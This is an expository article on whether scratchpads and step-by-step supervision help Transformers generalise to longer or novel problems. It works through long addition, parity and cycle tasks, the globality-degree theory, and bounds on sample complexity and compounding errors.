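# Scratchpads and Step-by-Step Supervision: Do They Help Neural Networks Generalise Beyond Their Training Data?

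## What are scratchpads and step supervision, and what counts as generalising?

A scratchpad is output in which a neural network writes intermediate results before it gives its final answer. Step supervision means training a network on worked examples, so that it learns to produce those intermediate results as well as the answer. Answer-only training gives the network only each problem and its final answer. Researchers compare the two training methods partly to see whether written steps help a network solve problems drawn from a different distribution than its training data. Solving such problems correctly is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

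In answer-only training on the sum 29 + 57, the network receives the text "2 9 + 5 7" and has to produce "8 6", without being shown the carry. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) kept the same input but gave language models a longer target, which works through the columns from right to left and uses the letter C for the carry.

| Line of the scratchpad | What happens in it |
|---|---|
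| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | The whole sum stands here, with nothing carried yet |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 and 7 make 16, so 6 goes down, 1 carries over, and both digits leave the sum |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and no digits remain |
| `0 8 6` | The final carry, a zero, moves to the front |

One marker opens the scratchpad, another closes it, and the answer "8 6" follows. Each line contains the information used to write the next: the digits still to add, the digits of the result so far, and the carry. This information is the state, and the step function is the rule that produces the next state from the problem and the current state. In long addition the rule is the same for every column, so a network that learned it on short sums might be able to apply it to long ones. Nye and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and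 ten digits, where the scratchpad gave larger models an advantage.

### How a language model writes its steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Nye and colleagues put spaces between digits to make each digit a separate token. Their models, like most in this literature, were Transformers. A Transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from the vectors at different positions, weighting some more than others, and a small network then transforms the result. In most language models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. The stack has the same number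 of layers for a ten-digit sum as for 2 + 2, so a model that answers immediately can do little to adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of the problem.

Attention on its own ignores the order of its inputs, so designers add a positional encoding to mark each token's position. The basic method adds a position vector to each token's vector (*Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models*, 2025). Another common method, RoPE, rotates the vectors inside the attention mechanism so that they reflect the distance between tokens (*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, 2026).

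The choice matters a good deal for longer problems. A network that has learned a separate vector for each absolute position has none for positions beyond its longest training input, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) claims that any encoding of absolute position rules out generalisation to longer sequences, and its experiments use no positional encodings. That claim seems too sweeping for encodings that come from a formula, which gives a value at every position, though the network will not have been trained on the later ones. Either way, a network can get a long sum wrong because it attends to the wrong digit, even if it adds each column correctly.

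A trained language model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the text so far and using the extended text to produce the next. Training usually uses teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. In the example above, it learns to predict the third line of the scratchpad after a correct second line. At test time, the model writes the second line itself. If it wrote "C: 0" there by mistake, even a correct next step would lead to the wrong answer, 76.

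Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish these two phases and quantify the familiar worry that errors accumulate. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε when all earlier tokens are right, it produces a fully correct answer of L tokens with probability of about (1 − ε)^L. For an error rate of 1 percent and an answer of 200 tokens, that is roughly 13 percent. The calculation assumes that teacher forcing has produced an accurate predictor, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's main point is that on some tasks it does not.

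Many of the experiments start from a model already trained on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text given the problem. For instance, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) counted errors only on the target tokens, so its models did not learn to predict the questions.

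Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user places a few worked examples in the input, which is called few-shot prompting, or adds a cue such as "Let's think step by step". The term chain of thought covers written reasoning whether it comes from training or prompting. A prompted model relies on what its earlier training contained, so its success is weak evidence of what training on steps would achieve. Anil and colleagues tried both prompting and training on the same problems and found that the two behaved quite differently as the problems grew longer.

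### Demonstrating steps, grading them, leaving room for them

The phrase "supervising the steps" can refer to three practices, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

In the addition example, someone writes out the correct steps and the model learns to reproduce them. This is demonstration, which is what "step supervision" means here.

In grading, the model writes its own steps and a person or a second model marks them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each model-written solution they were given, then trained a reward model to predict such marks. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formulas. An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is the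 sum of the scores for the T steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

The terms "process-based" and "outcome-based" can be confusing. Uesato and colleagues use "process-based" both for imitating written solutions and for grading individual steps. Their "outcome-based" models still write full solutions, but the training signal depends only on the final answer. Answer-only training gives the model no steps to write, so comparing process with outcome supervision is not the same as comparing step supervision with answer-only training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), often cited in favour of process supervision, is about grading. In that paper, a reward model trained on step-by-step marks was better at picking a correct solution out of 500 candidates than one trained on outcomes. This leaves open whether demonstrated steps help a model with longer problems.

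Training can also leave room for intermediate steps without specifying what should fill it. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, appended 10 or 50 copies of a meaningless "pause" token to each question and ignored the model's output until the last one. The pauses give the network extra vectors to compute with before it answers, and the training sets no target for them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, study a related case in which the model writes its own tokens into the space, again without direct supervision. They call this an "agnostic" scratchpad, in contrast to an "educated" one, whose intermediate targets come from someone who knows the task.

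### Four kinds of shift

A network generalises in the ordinary sense when it solves new problems from the same distribution as its training problems, such as another pair of two-digit numbers. OOD generalisation means solving problems from a different distribution, which can differ from the training distribution in several ways.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, sort the changes into task, length and format. They work with strings of letters and two main operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applying F1 and then F2 to APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN. Two of the examples below use their letter strings, the sums come from Nye and colleagues, and the translation example is from Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization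 of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*.

| Shift | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Sums of numbers with up to eight digits | Sums of numbers with nine or ten digits |
| New combinations of known steps | English to French; French to German | English to German, by way of French |
| Known steps on unfamiliar content | F1, then F2, on APPL | F1, then F2, on APPY, when no training string contained a Y |
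| Changed format | F2 twice on APPL | The same task with a stray, meaningless token among the letters |

Length generalisation is success on problems that need more steps than those in training. Anil and colleagues define a problem's length as the number of times its state changes on the way to the answer, which need not match the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues also separate the two. In their work, replacing APPL with APPLE lengthens the text without adding an operation, whereas applying another operation adds a step. This distinction helps diagnose failures, because a model that fails only on longer text may have trouble handling positions in the text rather than the steps.

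*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) argues that this kind of shift is harder than the usual OOD case, in which training and test data are fairly close. Short problems contain no information about how the additional parts of a long problem affect its answer. For example, eight-digit sums do not show what a ninth column does. The network must already tend, because of its design or the format of the data, to treat the ninth column like the others.

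A test of new combinations should use only individual steps that appear somewhere in training. Zhao and colleagues also run harsher tests with an operation that is absent from the training data. The data doesn't determine what that operation does, so a failure reveals little about the model's ability to combine steps.

The four shifts often occur together. Deleting a letter changes the format of APPL and also shortens it. A chain of nine operations is longer than a chain of three, and almost certainly a new combination too. A single accuracy figure may therefore reflect several difficulties, so it helps to check what the experimenters held fixed.

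### The test problems

Four problems recur in the experiments. One is long addition, from the example above, where problems get harder as the number of digits grows and an answer is correct only if every digit is right. The other three are yes-or-no questions. When the two answers are equally common, guessing scores 50 percent, so an accuracy of 55 percent is only slightly better than guessing.

The **parity** task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The natural scratchpad records the parity so far at each bit, from left to right. For the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, Anil and colleagues give the steps 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, where the last step is the answer and 0 means even. Abbe and colleagues write the bits as +1 and −1, which turns the scratchpad into a running product, yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁xᵢ. An experimenter can make the problem harder by adding bits, or can keep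 the string at 30 bits and vary the number of ones, as Anil and colleagues did in one version.

**The cycle task**, from Abbe and colleagues, presents a shuffled list of links between 2n nodes. The links form either one large cycle or two separate cycles of n nodes each, and the question is whether two marked nodes lie in the same cycle. Suppose the links run from a to x, x to q and q back to a, and from n to y, y to t and t back to n, with a and t marked. A scratchpad that follows the links from a reads a, x, q, a. The path returns to a without reaching t, so the answer is no. Any n − 1 of the links on their own give no information about the answer, which makes the task hard to learn from answers only. To test extra steps without changing the graph's size, Abbe and colleagues kept the graph at 24 nodes, trained on scratchpads with a path of 6 steps, and tested on paths of 12.

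*Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) turned the cycle task into pictures. The drawings have no marked nodes, and the model only has to tell whether each one shows one cycle or two.

**Maze solvability** comes from the same work. Each maze, rectangular or circular, consists of two regions with no passage between them. It has a blue start cell and a red end cell, and the model must decide whether a path connects them. Each step is an image in which the model colours more of the cells it can reach from the start, spreading outwards until it meets the end cell or has no reachable cells left to colour. Lotfi and colleagues call this series of images a chain-of-sketch (CoS). The size of the maze, the size of the regions and the distance between the two cells affect the difficulty.

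These problems are of little practical interest, since a short program can solve each of them. Researchers use them because a program can also write out the correct steps for any number of examples, and the difficulty can be set exactly. Natural data rarely allow this. Anil and colleagues found that long examples are scarce in both formal proofs and solutions to competition mathematics.

Artificial tasks also make it easier to say what counts as new. Nobody outside the companies that build large language models knows exactly what text the models were trained on, so a problem that seems unfamiliar may have been in the training data. Zhao and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by training models from scratch on letter strings. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been trained on web pages, which may well have contained some ten-digit sums, so for these models "out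 of distribution" can only mean outside the fine-tuning examples. Artificial tasks are less realistic, though. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, letter strings have none of the ambiguity of ordinary language, where brittleness may take subtler forms.

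## Why can steps make an unlearnable task learnable?

A Transformer can fail at a task because no setting of its weights gives the right answers, which researchers call a limit of expressivity. It can also fail because a correct setting exists but training never finds it, which they call a limit of learnability. In both cases the network does no better than guessing, and written steps can help. For parity and the cycle task, the difficulty seems to be mostly one of learnability.

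### What a Transformer can represent

A Transformer processes all positions in parallel within each layer, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another. The whole stack of layers runs again for each new token, so writing T steps raises this limit from the network's fixed depth to T, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains.

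Theorists make this precise by comparing Transformers with circuits of logic gates, a line of work that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey. A Transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. ("Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n², whereas 2ⁿ is exponential.)

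A Transformer can solve more problems when it writes out intermediate steps, and how many more depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows that for an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, while a number proportional to n is enough to imitate any machine with a fixed set of internal states. With polynomially many steps, an idealised Transformer can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). In the proof, the Transformer writes out the moves of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

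These results assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 separated two classes of algebraic circuits, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that it does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

A fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can count the ones in a string and check whether the count is even, so parity lies within TC⁰, and expressivity can't explain why it is hard to learn. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results do not directly imply that a Transformer can learn to use its steps.

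The clearest evidence that learning a task is a separate problem from performing it comes from networks that need the steps during training but not afterwards. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer Transformer can learn the parity of a hidden set of bits from worked steps, then learn to output the parity directly as training removes the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for the parity of k bits in a network with log₂ k layers. It also shows that without intermediate supervision, gradient-based training of such a network with polynomially many samples and queries cannot beat guessing. Weights that compute the parity without written steps therefore exist, but training needed the steps to find them.

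### The globality degree

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works only if some small change reduces the error a little. If a few pieces of the input already correlate with the answer, the network can learn that correlation first and improve from there. But when the answer correlates only with a large group of pieces taken together, the network may have nothing to start from.

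Abbe and colleagues turn this idea into a measure, the globality degree. Take a distribution D of inputs X, each with n tokens, and answers Y. Then glob(D) is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂_X ; Y) = n^(−O(1)).

Here X[S] stands for the tokens at the chosen positions, and P̂_X is the histogram of how often each token occurs in the input. The mutual information I measures how much these together reduce the uncertainty about Y. It is 0 if they reveal nothing about Y and 1 bit if they determine the answer to a balanced yes-or-no question. The right-hand side allows the information to shrink as problems get longer, but no faster than one over a fixed power of n. Information that shrinks like 2^(−n) does not meet this condition, since training would need exponentially many examples to detect it.

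The definition includes the histogram because a Transformer can easily count how often each token appears. If a network ignores its positional encodings, these counts are the only information it has about the input.

We can see where the degree comes from for parity in a small case, leaving the histogram aside for now. Suppose the answer is the parity of the first three bits of a longer random string.

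| First two bits | Third bit is 0 | Third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | even | odd |
| 0 1 | odd | even |
| 1 0 | odd | even |
| 1 1 | even | odd |

Each row contains one "even" and one "odd", so someone who knows the first two bits still has to guess. The same is true of any other pair, but all three bits together determine the answer. In general, any k − 1 of the relevant bits give no information about the answer, and Abbe and colleagues give the degree as k for k up to n/2. However, the histogram gives a faint hint about a missing bit, which may lower the degree by a constant, but the degree still grows with k.

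The parity of *all* the bits is an exception. The histogram gives the number of ones, which determines the answer, so the degree is low. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some Transformer with the right setup can learn it, but other work suggests that this is hard in practice. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning full parity with steps and a much weaker one without them. The weaker guarantee does not prove that learning fails without steps, but the paper also cites a result by Hahn and Rofin that the loss landscape for Transformers on this task is very steep, which makes good weights hard to reach.

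For the cycle task, take n = 3, with nodes a and t marked. The two kinds of graph can look like this:

| Graph | Links |
|---|---|
| Two cycles | a→x, x→q, q→a, t→n, n→y, y→t |
| One cycle | a→x, x→q, q→t, t→n, n→y, y→a |

The graphs differ only in where two of the links end. In each graph, 6 of the 15 possible pairs of links join end to end and 9 do not. Node names change at random from one example to the next, so they do not show which graph a pair came from, and neither do the marks. Two links therefore carry no information about the answer. Abbe and colleagues prove more generally that any n − 1 links have the same distribution in both cases, so the degree is at least n.

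In this example, three links can be enough to tell whether the graph has one cycle or two. If they form a closed triangle, there are two cycles; if they form an unbroken path, there is one. But only 2 of the 20 possible triples in the two-cycle graph are triangles, and only 6 of the 20 in the one-cycle graph are unbroken paths. The links are shuffled, so the network has no way to pick the right positions in advance. With n = 12, there are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12 of the 24 links, and only 2 of them form a full cycle in the two-cycle graph. Abbe and colleagues calculate that the information in n links shrinks exponentially as n grows.

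### Training on answers alone

Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with roughly 10, 25 and 85 million weights to answer the cycle task without steps. Each iteration used 512 new examples. The number of iterations needed to reach 95 percent accuracy rose roughly exponentially with n, and the 10-million-weight model failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations when n was 7 or more. By then it had seen about 51 million examples, although the graph at n = 7 has only 14 nodes.

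Including easier examples helped. When the training set mixed graphs of sizes 2 to 7, the model began to improve on size 7 within the first 30,000 iterations. This is consistent with the theory, because the small graphs lower the degree of the whole mixture.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture, proved under specific assumptions, that standard fully connected networks need on the order of d^(k−1) gradient steps to learn the parity of k out of d bits. With 100 bits, that is around 10,000 steps for k = 3 and 10¹⁸ for k = 10. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) cites a similar result that methods that learn only from correlations with the answer need at least on the order of n^k examples, where n is the number of bits.

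The answers contain enough information to work out which bits count in a hidden parity. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about those bits. Solving the equations recovers the hidden set efficiently, as *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes. So for clean data the obstacle is the training method. If some of the answers are wrong, the problem seems hard for every method, since the best known algorithm takes time of about 2^(d/log d) for d bits.

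### The conjecture and what Theorem 1 proves

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, if the inputs are reasonably well behaved, a Transformer trained from scratch can reach better-than-chance accuracy in polynomial time if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows. This modest standard, called weak learning, requires an advantage over guessing of at least one over some power of n.

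Their Theorem 1 proves the negative half for one variant of the cycle task. The graph has 3n nodes in n layers of three. Each node links to one node in the next layer, and the last layer links back to the first. The graph forms either a single cycle of length 3n, with probability 2/3, or three cycles of length n. The links from each layer to the next act as a shuffle of three items. There are three cycles exactly when applying all the shuffles in order returns every item to its starting place.

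The proof relies on the Transformer starting with random position vectors, so it has no built-in bias towards any order of the input. Suppose someone secretly swapped some neighbouring shuffles before computing the answers. This version would be exactly as hard for the network to learn as the original. But the order of the shuffles affects the result, and the answers to two such versions are almost uncorrelated on average.

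No gradient can point towards all of these unrelated targets at once. The squared difference between the true gradient and the gradient for random labels, averaged over the versions, shrinks in proportion to 2^(−n/6). So after any polynomial number of training steps, the network's weights have almost the same distribution as if it had trained on random labels.

A fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can solve this variant, so expressivity is not the obstacle here either. The circuit needs two rounds of counting, one to track the parity of the shuffles so far and one to take a sum modulo 3.

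The theorem assumes a Transformer of polynomial size with random initial weights, in which every position can attend to every other. It also assumes that training uses gradients over the whole distribution, or over very large batches, and that these gradients are clipped and either noisy or applied to weights of limited precision. In the models used for the training runs, however, each position could attend only to earlier ones, and the position vectors were learned. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that restricted attention or a well-chosen positional encoding might make some tasks of higher degree learnable. In 2026, *A Sharper Picture* still describes the general claim as conjectural. The theorem is strong evidence that answer-only training can fail on a solvable task, but the degree is not yet an established test of learnability for every Transformer.

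### How steps lower the degree

A scratchpad replaces the single jump from input to answer with a series of targets, and the network can use the input and all earlier targets to predict each one. Abbe and colleagues extend the definition of degree to this case. The degree of the series is the smallest k such that, for every target, some set of at most k earlier tokens, together with the histogram, carries usable information about that target. Because this must hold for every target, one hard step is enough to keep the degree high.

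| Task | Degree without steps | Degree with steps | What a step uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of k bits | k | 2 | The running product and the next bit |
| Cycle task | At least n | 3 | The current node and the two ends of a link |

For parity, each running product depends on just two tokens, however long the string is.

In the cycle task, the network has to find the right link in a shuffled list. Abbe and colleagues call the link-following scratchpad a depth-first search. If the path has reached x and the first link in the list begins at x, the other end of that link is the next node. This happens in only about one example out of 2n, but that fraction shrinks only polynomially as n grows, so the correlation is strong enough for training to detect. The final label is easy to predict once the scratchpad contains the path.

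A low degree indicates only that weak learning is possible, but a network has to get every step right to use a scratchpad. Abbe and colleagues note that their measure is mostly relevant where weak learning leads to strong learning, as it did in their experiments. Given running products to imitate, a small model learned the parity of the first 200 bits out of 400, and the number of iterations stayed low for all ten random seeds. Given the depth-first path, it learned the cycle task easily as n grew. *Learning through Internalization* adds theoretical support, crediting Kim and Suzuki (2024) with a proof that Transformers can learn parity efficiently from supervised steps.

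Abbe and colleagues saw a related pattern when they asked GPT-4 questions about who is taller than whom. GPT-4 did much better when it could reason in writing than when it had to answer only yes or no. Without written reasoning, it was close to guessing on all but the shortest chains of comparisons. This evidence is weaker because it comes from prompting.

### Room to write, but no targets

Abbe and colleagues' second theorem suggests that extra computation alone does not explain why steps help. It keeps the task and assumptions of Theorem 1 but adds an agnostic scratchpad of polynomial length, meaning one whose contents are not supervised. Training adjusts the weights according to the final answer's error, averaged over all the scratchpads the network might produce. The network still does no better than guessing, for essentially the same reason as in Theorem 1: the final answers do not provide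 a usable gradient, and the scratchpad adds no other source of information.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested the same idea on parity with small Transformers.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy on parity |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 100 percent at every length from 8 to 256 |
| Final answer only | 66 percent at length 8, 50 percent beyond |
| Filler tokens in place of steps, then the answer | 66 percent at length 8, 50 percent beyond |

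The filler tokens gave the network as much room as the written steps did, but they did not help. In another condition, models wrote no steps but were given the running results as extra training targets, and they solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. This is the most informative of the four comparisons because it separates the intermediate targets from the act of writing them down, and on parity the targets made the difference.

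A sequence of easier problems can provide much of this guidance without labelled steps. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* trains a network in phases, first on the parity of a few bits and then on the parity of one more bit each time. The network's intermediate steps are unlabelled vectors, but training in one phase makes its vector predict the parity that the next phase needs. On hidden parities, this did substantially better than ordering the data by difficulty alone.

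Theorem 2 assumes a network that starts from random weights, so it doesn't settle whether a model already trained on a lot of text can find useful steps through reinforcement learning on final answers.

### How many examples does a learner need?

The results so far concern gradient descent. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) ask instead how many examples any learner would need, even one with unlimited computing time. They answer this almost completely, using a framework that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025.

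In this framework, an unknown rule f reads a string of bits and produces the next bit. The rule starts from an input x and runs T times, appending its output to the string each time, and the last bit is the answer. The learner knows that f belongs to a family of rules F, but not which rule it is. Each training example contains x and the last bit in answer-only training, or x and all T bits in step supervision. In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting the last bit for a new input from the same distribution as the training inputs.

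The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffice for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It depends on how rich the family of rules is, as measured by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels matches some rule in the family.

For step supervision, Hanneke and colleagues prove that if F has a finite VC dimension, the number of examples is at most

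(c/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c depends only on F. The length T does not appear. Joshi and colleagues had a bound that grew with log T, and it was an open question whether any growth was necessary.

Part of the reason is that a chain of T bits gives the learner T separate examples of the same rule, f, which produces the first bit from x, the second from x and the first bit, and so on. To remove the remaining log T, Hanneke and colleagues designed a learner that compresses its training set to a few chains, from which it can reconstruct correct predictions for all the others.

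Without the steps, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T but no faster. Joshi and colleagues proved this upper limit and found families that reach it. Hanneke and colleagues show that practically every natural rate between constant and linear also occurs for some family.

| Training signal | Growth with T | Increase from T = 10 to T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps shown | None in the upper bound | None |
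| Answers only, most favourable families | Constant | None |
| Answers only, intermediate families | log T | 3 times |
| Answers only, intermediate families | √T | 10 times |
| Answers only, worst families | T | 100 times |

In one of the worst families, each rule contains a secret infinite sequence of bits. The rule writes the next bit when given any opening stretch of that sequence, and writes 0 when given anything else. An answer-only example reveals at most one secret bit, T places beyond the end of the input. For T inputs of different lengths, the answers can be T unrelated bits, so none of them helps to predict another. A single example with the full chain written out reveals T consecutive bits.

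Steps do not always reduce the number of examples needed. For the most favourable families, answers alone work about as well, however long the computation is. The constant c can also be large, since in the general proof it may grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For simple rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold, the bound is much better, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

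The usual training method can fail to learn a task even when the task needs few examples, as with hidden parities.

### Beyond the training distribution

All of these results are about new problems from the training distribution. Even the bound that does not depend on T assumes that training and test chains have the same length. A network that can't beat guessing on problems like those it trained on is unlikely to solve longer ones. Learning the training distribution is therefore a precondition for OOD generalisation, but it does not guarantee it, with or without steps.

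Abbe and colleagues show that a model trained only on answers can score well without learning the task. They trained a model to say whether two nodes were connected in random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 links, and it reached about 80 percent accuracy. A crude rule scores about 82 percent by answering "not connected" if no link leaves the first node or none enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. The model's answers largely matched this rule. The random graphs had a low globality degree because such clues were available. On graphs made of separate cycles, where every node has a link in and a link out, the model always answered "connected" and scored 50 percent, even for nodes two links apart.

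Step supervision removes the need for that kind of shortcut, but the learned procedure may still be tied to the training problems. In the 24-node cycle task, the model trained on 6-step paths soon reached perfect accuracy on new graphs of the same kind but failed on 12-step paths. Each step has the same low globality degree at either length, so this measure does not predict the failure. Abbe and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to the number of steps. The model handled the longer paths after they switched to an inductive scratchpad, in which each new state depends only on the question and the previous state.

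## When should learned steps carry over to longer problems?

A long problem can be new to a network even if the network has practised every step it requires. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, illustrate this with multiplication. Suppose a model has trained only on products of two single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition. It has never seen 7 × 26, but it can reach the answer using those three operations.

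| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| 2 | 10 × 14 = 140 |
| 3 | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| 4 | 140 + 42 = 182 |

A model that answers immediately would need to have learned two-digit products. A model that works in steps only needs to perform each step reliably, and it can take as many steps as the problem requires. This is the main theoretical reason to expect step supervision to help with length generalisation. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a fixed rule chooses each small calculation, whereas a real model also has to learn which calculation comes next.

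The argument depends on three conditions, one of which is that the state contains everything the next step needs. In long addition, that includes the carry. Without it, the column 2 + 5 could produce a 7 or an 8, and the network could not learn which is correct, however much it was trained. When Liang and colleagues removed part of the state from their worked examples, accuracy on longer chains fell.

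The same rule must also apply at every step, as it does for each column in long addition. If a procedure had a special rule for its ninth step, a network trained on only eight steps would have no examples of that rule to learn from.

Finally, the states that arise in long problems must resemble those in the training data. This condition is easy to break without noticing. In Nye and colleagues' addition scratchpad, the digits still to add and the digits of the result so far together cover at most eight columns in training, but ten columns on every line of a ten-digit sum. So no line of the longer scratchpad looks quite like a training line. Only the last remaining digit of each number and the carry, which determine the next step, are familiar. The network will succeed if it has learned to find these and ignore the other digits.

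This may be what went wrong when Abbe and colleagues tested their model on longer paths in the cycle task. The next node depended only on the current node and the list of links, but the scratchpad also contained the whole path so far, which was longer than any path in training.

### A bound on the final error

Liang and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem. Their model reads a state of fixed length, writes k new tokens, adds them to the end of the state and drops the oldest k. It does this T times, and the last k tokens are the answer. The training data contain n separate examples of each step, each pairing a correct state with the correct next k tokens. They include no complete solutions to the target problem and no problems paired with final answers.

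For a predictor trained to minimise its error on these examples, the bound has the form

final risk ≤ c · k · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + a term of order k√(T/n).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Final risk | The average loss on the answer when the model works from its own earlier steps |
| r₁, …, r_T | The average loss on each step, starting from a correct state, for the best predictor that the network could represent |
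| T | The number of steps |
| k | The number of tokens written at each step |
| n | The number of training examples for each step |
| c | The largest possible loss on one token, divided by log 2 |

The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Liang and colleagues cap this loss to limit the effect of a single very bad guess. If the cap treats every probability below 1 percent as 1 percent, the largest loss is about 4.6 and c is about 6.6. The factor c · k does not depend on T, but the sum in brackets has T terms and will usually grow as the chain gets longer.

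The proof splits the chain at its first mistake. Before that, the model's states match the correct ones, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step i is at most the model's error rate on correct states at that step. If the model writes a wrong token, it gave the correct one a probability of at most a half. The loss is then at least log 2 on that token, and at least (log 2)/k when averaged over the k tokens of the step. A model with a small average loss therefore cannot make many mistakes. After the first mistake, the proof uses the largest possible loss. Adding up the chances of a first mistake at each step gives the sum in the bound.

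This reasoning also connects teacher forcing with actual use. The risks on the right of the bound are measured when the earlier steps are correct, as in training, while the risk on the left is measured when the model builds on its own earlier steps. The theorem does not guarantee that training will make the step risks small.

The second term accounts for limited training data. With n examples of a step, a predictor's average loss on those examples typically differs from its true average loss by about 1/√n. If each step had its own predictor, these differences could add up to T/√n over T steps. A shared predictor learns from all nT examples, so the difference is about 1/√(nT) per step, or √(T/n) over T steps. Ignoring constants, sharing a predictor across 100 steps with 10,000 examples each reduces the term from 1 to 0.1.

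This improvement assumes that n stays the same as T grows. If the total number of examples N is fixed instead, longer chains leave fewer examples for each step, and the term becomes T/√N, which is again proportional to T. No proof can improve on √(T/n) in general, because Liang and colleagues construct a task on which the trained predictor has an excess of that order.

This seems to conflict with the result of Hanneke and colleagues, in which the number of examples did not depend on T. They assume that some rule in the family is always right and train on complete chains, whereas Liang and colleagues allow even the best available predictor to make mistakes.

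### When the steps shift as well

The bound covers problems that combine their parts in new ways. It assumes that the training examples for step i come from the same distribution as the states at step i of a correctly solved target problem. A network trained on eight-digit sums has no such examples for ten-digit sums.

Liang and colleagues handle this case with an extra term. Let Dᵢ be the distribution of correct states and next steps at step i of the target problem, and let Qᵢ be the distribution that the training examples come from. The discrepancy between them is

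disc(Dᵢ, Qᵢ) = the largest value of |risk under Dᵢ − risk under Qᵢ| for any predictor in the family.

The bound adds these discrepancies over all T steps, doubles each one for the trained predictor, and multiplies the total by c · k. If the two distributions match at every step, the extra term is zero.

For long addition in the format above, the extra term is likely to be very large. A large family of networks will include some that handle eight-column lines perfectly and ten-column lines badly, and the worst of them sets the discrepancy. The bound then exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. A network may still add the longer numbers correctly, but that would have to be because training favoured a predictor that ignores the irrelevant digits, and the theorem doesn't address which predictors training favours.

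So the theorem gives much better support for new combinations of familiar steps than for longer problems. It can also cover longer problems if the state looks the same at every length.

### How small errors compound

Even if all three conditions hold, accuracy will fall on longer chains unless the steps are perfect. If each step is right with probability p and a single wrong step spoils the answer, a chain of T steps is right with probability p^T. This is Bachmann and Nagarajan's formula for tokens, applied to steps.

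| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

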